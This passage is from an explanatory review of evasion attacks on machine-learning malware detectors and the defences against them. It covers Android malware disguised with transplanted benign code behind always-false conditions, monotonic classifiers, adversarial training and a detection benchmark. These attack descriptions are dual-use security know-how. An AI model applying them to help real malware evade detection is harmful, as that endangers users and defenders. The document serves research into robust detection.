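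The objection is sound for anyone asking whether a given detector can be evaded today. A file that crashes is not an attack on any detector, but a file that looks odd fails only if a person or program checks for oddness. The 2020 formalism allows for this, because the attacker specifies the tests and clean-up operations, and either list can be empty. Pierazzi and colleagues classify a Windows attack as a problem-space attack while noting that it considered no plausibility tests. They do insist that researchers state their choices. The stricter reading persists in *REPLICANT*, which appeared two months after *DroidBreaker* and lists all four as criteria that an attack must meet.

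### Using the constraints for defence

Limits on the attacker can help the defender. If the available edits can only raise features, and the classifier is monotonic, meaning its score never falls when a feature rises, then no permitted edit can lower the score. A file that the detector already catches therefore has no feature-space attack and, by the first theorem, no problem-space attack.

In the five-feature detector, this would mean replacing the negative weights of B, C and D with zero. The malware would then score at least +2.0 whatever the attacker adds. But a legitimate app that has A, B, C and D would also score +2.0, up from −1.1, because the detector would no longer count any feature as evidence that a program is harmless.

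Gimenez and colleagues worked out this defence for Windows programs in three propositions. They start from a list M of the transformations the attacker can use, and call a detector robust if no sequence of these transformations can change its verdict from "malicious" to "benign".

The first proposition is that a detector is robust if the transformations in M can never lower a feature and the classifier is monotonic. Conversely, the second is that any robust detector can be rewritten as a step that reprocesses the features, followed by a monotonic classifier. The detector's own verdict could serve as the single reprocessed feature, because by definition the attacker can't change it from malicious to benign. The second proposition therefore doesn't show how to find a detector that is both robust and accurate.

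The third proposition covers some edits that lower a feature. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network, ERDALT, whose first layer learns such combinations from examples of attacks. The network is robust if the vector can change in only finitely many ways and all of them appear in its training data, because any sequence of edits is then a sum of known changes, and the first layer turns each of them into an increase or no change.

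To measure how much accuracy monotonic classifiers lose, they compared them with ordinary classifiers on two sets of features. One was EMBER, the standard set of several thousand, and the other was a set of 40 hand-picked features that an attacker can easily raise but not lower, such as the number of sections in a program. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one; guessing gives 50%. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malware samples that were still detected after all eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds. Gradient-boosted trees are decision trees trained in sequence to correct one another's errors.

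| Features | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
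| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

With the hand-picked features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 points for the trees and 21 for the neural network. The ordinary neural network also withstood every attack, so most of the measured protection came from the choice of features. The monotonic versions add protection against untested attacks that use the same kinds of edit. On EMBER, a monotonic network did worse than an ordinary one on both measures, because EMBER includes proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content.

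An earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware, by Inigo Incer and colleagues (2018), lowered the detection rate by about 13% on average. Herzog, McFadden and Lorenzo Cavallaro (a co-author of the 2020 study) report in *More Is Never Less* (2026) that most of this loss is avoidable. Their Android detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so added content can raise a value but never lower it. A final step with no negative weights turns these values into a score. Over 30 months of test data, none of five attacks evaded MalSets, and under attack it had the best balance of missed malware and false alarms among the detectors compared.

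All five attacks only add content, however. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or obfuscate features, but leave such attacks out of scope. Scano and colleagues hide existing features, so their attack falls outside the guarantee. The guarantee of Gimenez and colleagues has a similar gap, because their 40 features are hard to lower only for someone without the malware's source code. A criminal who rents malware may not have the code, but the person who wrote it does. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the protection depends on whether the list of transformations matches what attackers can do.

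Chen and colleagues included deletions in their list. They trained a neural network on the structure of PDFs and used formal verification to check its verdict under every insertion or deletion within a set limit, such as changes confined to one main branch of the file. Averaged over three such limits, the verdict provably held for 92% of 3,416 malicious PDFs, and the network raised false alarms on 0.56% of benign files. Attackers who ignored the limits could still evade the network, but one search method needed up to 21 times as many edits as it did against ordinary classifiers.

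Even a complete list of edits to malware would omit attacks that start with a benign app and add as little malicious code as possible. A monotonic classifier guarantees that a malicious file stays above the threshold when someone adds to it, but a benign app starts with a low score, below the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues suggested this attack in 2020 but did not try it, because they had no collection of apps with the malicious lines marked.

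## The 2020 Android experiment and its later re-tests

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their formal account on Android apps to see whether an attacker could automatically produce thousands of altered apps that met all four constraints and got past a detector, even one hardened against evasion.

### DREBIN and Sec-SVM

The first target was DREBIN, which Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014 and has since become the standard test case for Android malware detection. DREBIN examines an app without running it. It lists the permissions, hardware, components, sensitive system functions and web addresses that appear in the app's manifest and code. Each possible item is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it doesn't. A linear support vector machine then scores the app and labels it malicious if the score is positive.

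Such a classifier is easy to evade if a few features have very large weights. Suppose a malicious app scores +1.8, and a feature common in benign apps has a weight of −2.0 (invented numbers). Adding that one feature makes the score negative. Sec-SVM, a variant from 2017, limits the size of every weight during training, which spreads the evidence over many features. With a limit of 0.25, an attacker would need to add at least eight features to cancel the same score.

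The limit makes the detector less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues chose a limit that lowered the AUC by no more than two percentage points, but before any attack Sec-SVM detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), compared with 5,330 (90%) for DREBIN. They attributed part of the loss to their own training code, which found slightly worse weights than the standard software did.

### How the attack and the test worked

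The attack copied blocks of code from benign apps into malicious ones. It placed them behind conditions that were always false, so that the code would never run but DREBIN would still count its features. The attack ranked the blocks by their estimated total effect on the score, including the effect of side-effect features. It also avoided additions that would look suspicious, such as permissions that Android classes as dangerous.

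The attacker in this experiment knew the training data, features, algorithm and learned weights, whereas Šrndić and Laskov had to rely on a surrogate classifier in 2014. The Android results are therefore close to the worst case for a defender.

The apps came from AndroZoo, a large research archive, and dated from 2017 and 2018. The dataset had 152,632 benign apps and 17,625 malicious ones, about 10% of the total. Pierazzi and colleagues counted an app as benign if no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They discarded apps flagged by one to three scanners, which probably made detection easier than it would be in practice.

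Pierazzi and colleagues trained the detectors on a random two-thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest. A random split usually makes a detector look more accurate, because malware changes over time and the detector trains on apps from the same period as the test apps. They chose it because, with newer test apps, they could not have told whether an app escaped because of the attack or because it was unfamiliar. They also considered this the hardest setting for the attacker, since a detector should be most confident about apps that resemble its training data. They used only one split because running all the configurations took about a month.

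### Success rates with the failures counted

The attack started only from malware that the detector had caught, and it ran in two versions. One stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold. The other continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps.

Every app that the attack managed to build evaded detection, in all four combinations of detector and version. Pierazzi and colleagues reported this as a success rate of 100%. But the attack did not manage to build every app:

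| Detector | Where the attack stopped | Detected malware turned into an evasive app | All test malware missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just past the threshold | 89.5% | 91% |
| DREBIN | Well past the threshold | 85.0% | 87% |
| Sec-SVM | Just past the threshold | 80.4% | 86% |
| Sec-SVM | Well past the threshold | 73.3% | 82% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. It adds the malware that each detector missed before the attack, and assumes that the detector still catches an app if the attack fails to build a new version of it. Counted this way, Sec-SVM's advantage over DREBIN shrinks from about 9 points to 4 when the attack stops just past the threshold, and from about 12 points to 5 when it goes further, because Sec-SVM missed more malware before the attack.

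Pierazzi and colleagues left failed builds out of their success rate because the failures came from bugs in FlowDroid, the research software they used to analyse and modify the apps. That is reasonable for testing whether evasion is possible in principle, but the lower rates, which count failed builds, are more relevant to an attacker using these tools. Builds also failed more often when the attack had to add more code, so Sec-SVM made the attack somewhat harder, if only because the software was unreliable.

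Modifying the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes, so speed was not much of an obstacle.

### Why counting features overstated Sec-SVM's robustness

The original evaluation of Sec-SVM measured an attacker's effort by the number of features the attacker had to change. Sec-SVM does well on this measure, and the 2020 attack had to add more features to evade it than to evade DREBIN. But when Pierazzi and colleagues compared general statistics of the finished apps, those that evaded Sec-SVM looked much like those that evaded DREBIN, and the great majority stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that the feature count had overstated the protection, because changing more features did not require a correspondingly larger change to the app.

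A re-test by Scano and colleagues makes the point clearer. They ran a repaired version of the 2020 attack on 100 malicious apps, using a related collection from 2014 to 2018, and compared it with a hypothetical attacker who can switch individual features on and off without side effects. These are the average numbers of changed features:

| | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical attacker in feature space | 1.0 | 6.2 |
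| 2020 attack, as planned | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 2020 attack, in the finished app | 20.7 | 26.6 |

In feature space, evading Sec-SVM takes about six times as many changes as evading DREBIN. In the finished apps, the ratio is only about 1.3. The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, since the hypothetical attacker may also hide features while the 2020 attack only adds them. Even so, if evading DREBIN already means adding about 20 features, having to add six more to evade Sec-SVM doesn't make the attack much harder.

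The table also shows a weakness in the attack. The attack was planned around the side effects of the chosen blocks, but not the features in the dependencies that FlowDroid imported with them. The finished apps contained on average 913.5 altered components and were about 24% larger than the originals. The extra features didn't prevent evasion, but the unplanned code gave the apps many more ways to break.

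### Whether the malware still worked

Pierazzi and colleagues argued that the attack preserved the malware's behaviour because it removed nothing and the added code never ran. They also excluded one kind of component that could have changed what users saw, for instance by offering the malicious app as a way to open PDF files. To check quickly for serious damage, they ran a smoke test, installing and starting each altered app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They acknowledged that this test could not cover everything an app does.

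Passing a smoke test is especially weak evidence that malware still works. Malicious code often runs in the background without visible signs, so an app can open normally after its harmful part has stopped working. Some malware also detects emulators and behaves differently on them.

Scano and colleagues compared how altered and original apps behaved on a real phone. They installed each pair and had software tap through both apps in the same systematic order for four minutes, while recording crashes and calls to security-related Android functions. An altered app passed if it did not crash, none of the added code ran, and it made every kind of recorded call that the original had made.

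The original attack code did very badly. It built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, because the always-false conditions were incompatible with the software that inserted the code. Scano and colleagues fixed this, and then fixed a second fault in the way FlowDroid imported dependencies:

| Version of the 2020 attack | Passed the smoke test | Ran without crashing | Matched the original's behaviour |
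|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| After the first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| After both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

After the first repair, all 100 apps passed the smoke test, but when Scano and colleagues ran 50 of them on the phone, none worked. Android blocked some of the imported code from loading, and the apps crashed as they started.

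The final figure is uncertain because Scano and colleagues list 32 of 50 (64%) as passing in their results table but 38 (76%) in the text. With a sample of 50, chance alone could shift either figure by more than ten points. Scano and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the always-false conditions, which run even though the code behind them doesn't, and which can affect what the app does next.

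A mismatch in recorded calls does not prove the malware was broken. In the same evaluation, Scano and colleagues blamed two mismatches in other altered apps on the monitoring software, which had failed to record every call. But a four-minute run can also miss a function that the attack did break.

It is harder to explain why the 2020 study built most of its apps and the re-test built almost none. The re-test used Android 11, which came out after the 2020 paper, so changes in Android or in the research software may be part of the reason. Scano and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, so they had an interest in showing that earlier ones failed. However, they repaired the 2020 attack, and the repaired version evaded both detectors every time. Their results support the claim that real Android malware can evade these detectors, but contradict the claim that an app will behave as before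 as long as the added code never runs.

### Training detectors on altered apps

Since limiting the weights gave little protection, researchers turned to adversarial training. Smutz and Stavrou had used an early form of it on PDFrate, and Šrndić and Laskov had found that it worked only against the attack the defender expected. The modern version has a standard mathematical form:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

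Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, such as its weights. The average runs over the training apps, each with a feature vector x and a correct label y. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender thinks an attacker could produce, and the loss L measures how wrong the classifier is. The inner step searches for the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that version. Training alternates between the two steps.

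Cortellazzi and colleagues added a study of adversarial training in several scenarios to the extended version of the 2020 paper. They still concluded that "adversarial-malware as a service", in which criminals would sell automatically disguised malware, is a realistic threat. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues consider it a basic but under-explored question whether adversarial training finds and strengthens a malware classifier's weak areas while keeping it accurate on unaltered files.

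How well retraining works depends heavily on how the defender fills Δ(x). Altering feature vectors is far easier than building apps. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested whether training on altered vectors was enough to protect Android detectors. Detectors retrained on feature-space attacks were less effective against attacks that changed real apps, and in some cases completely ineffective. Retraining on one real-app attack could protect against other real-app attacks.

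This is consistent with the first theorem of the 2020 study, under which a detector that resists every permitted change to its features also resists every real attack. Retraining covers only the examples that a particular attack generates. A feature-space attack on DREBIN tends to produce vectors with one or two well-chosen changes, while a real app altered by transplantation has 20 or more. A classifier can learn to handle the first kind of vector and still misclassify the second.

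The quality of the search used to generate training examples also matters. *REPLICANT* compared two search methods that drew on the same stock of transplantable code. One was the 2020 attack, which picks the most promising blocks in order. The other used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which additions work. Both had full access to the detector, as a defender hardening their own model would.

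The learned attack and the 2020 attack each succeeded less than 17% of the time against detectors trained on the learned attack's examples. Detectors trained on the 2020 attack's examples were over five times more vulnerable to the learned attack. A weak search doesn't find the worst cases, so the classifier never trains on them.

The protection also weakened when the attacker gained code blocks that the defender had not used in training. Adversarial training therefore still requires the defender to anticipate the attacker, as it did in 2014, but the defender must now anticipate a set of possible edits rather than one specific attack. Unlike a monotonic classifier, a detector trained this way is not guaranteed to resist even attacks that only add code.

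Detectors lose accuracy as apps change, a problem the 2020 experiment deliberately set aside by splitting its data at random. To keep a detector up to date, operators may use active learning, in which people label a small selection of new apps and the detector trains on them. *REPLICANT* found that this restored the accuracy of hardened detectors but made them easier to evade. A modified procedure kept both accuracy and robustness.

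### A benchmark with separate scores

Research groups choose their own data, attacks and thresholds, which makes defences hard to compare. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, created a common test called ELSA-RAMD and ran it as a competition at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning. One track tests detectors against attacks on feature vectors, another tests them against attacks on real apps, and a third measures how well they handle newer apps. All entrants must use DREBIN's features, and the training data contain 1,461,078 of them. Detectors may raise false alarms on at most 1% of benign apps, so they can't do well by flagging almost everything.

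Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. Their system places several neural networks in a fixed order. Each network either classifies the app or passes it on, depending on a condition such as its confidence. The researchers trained the networks differently, some with adversarial training, so that an alteration that evades one is less likely to evade the next. They argue that their system, unlike a detector that averages many models, does not give an attacker a single score to lower bit by bit.

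DeepTrust had the highest detection rate on unaltered malware, and it beat the next-best competitor by up to 266% on altered feature vectors and up to 217% on altered apps. These are relative margins at the points most favourable to DeepTrust, and they imply that the competition was weak. If 266% means that DeepTrust detected 3.66 times as much altered malware, the runner-up detected at most 27% of it at that point. By the same reasoning, the runner-up detected at most 32% of the altered apps at the point where DeepTrust's lead on them was largest. DREBIN and Sec-SVM were both among the entrants that met the limit on false alarms.

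The attacker in the feature-space track could query the detector without limit and see its confidence scores, but had limited knowledge of how the model was built. Pierazzi and colleagues had given their attacker full knowledge of Sec-SVM. An attacker who knew the order of DeepTrust's networks and the conditions for passing an app from one to the next could target whichever network would make the final decision.
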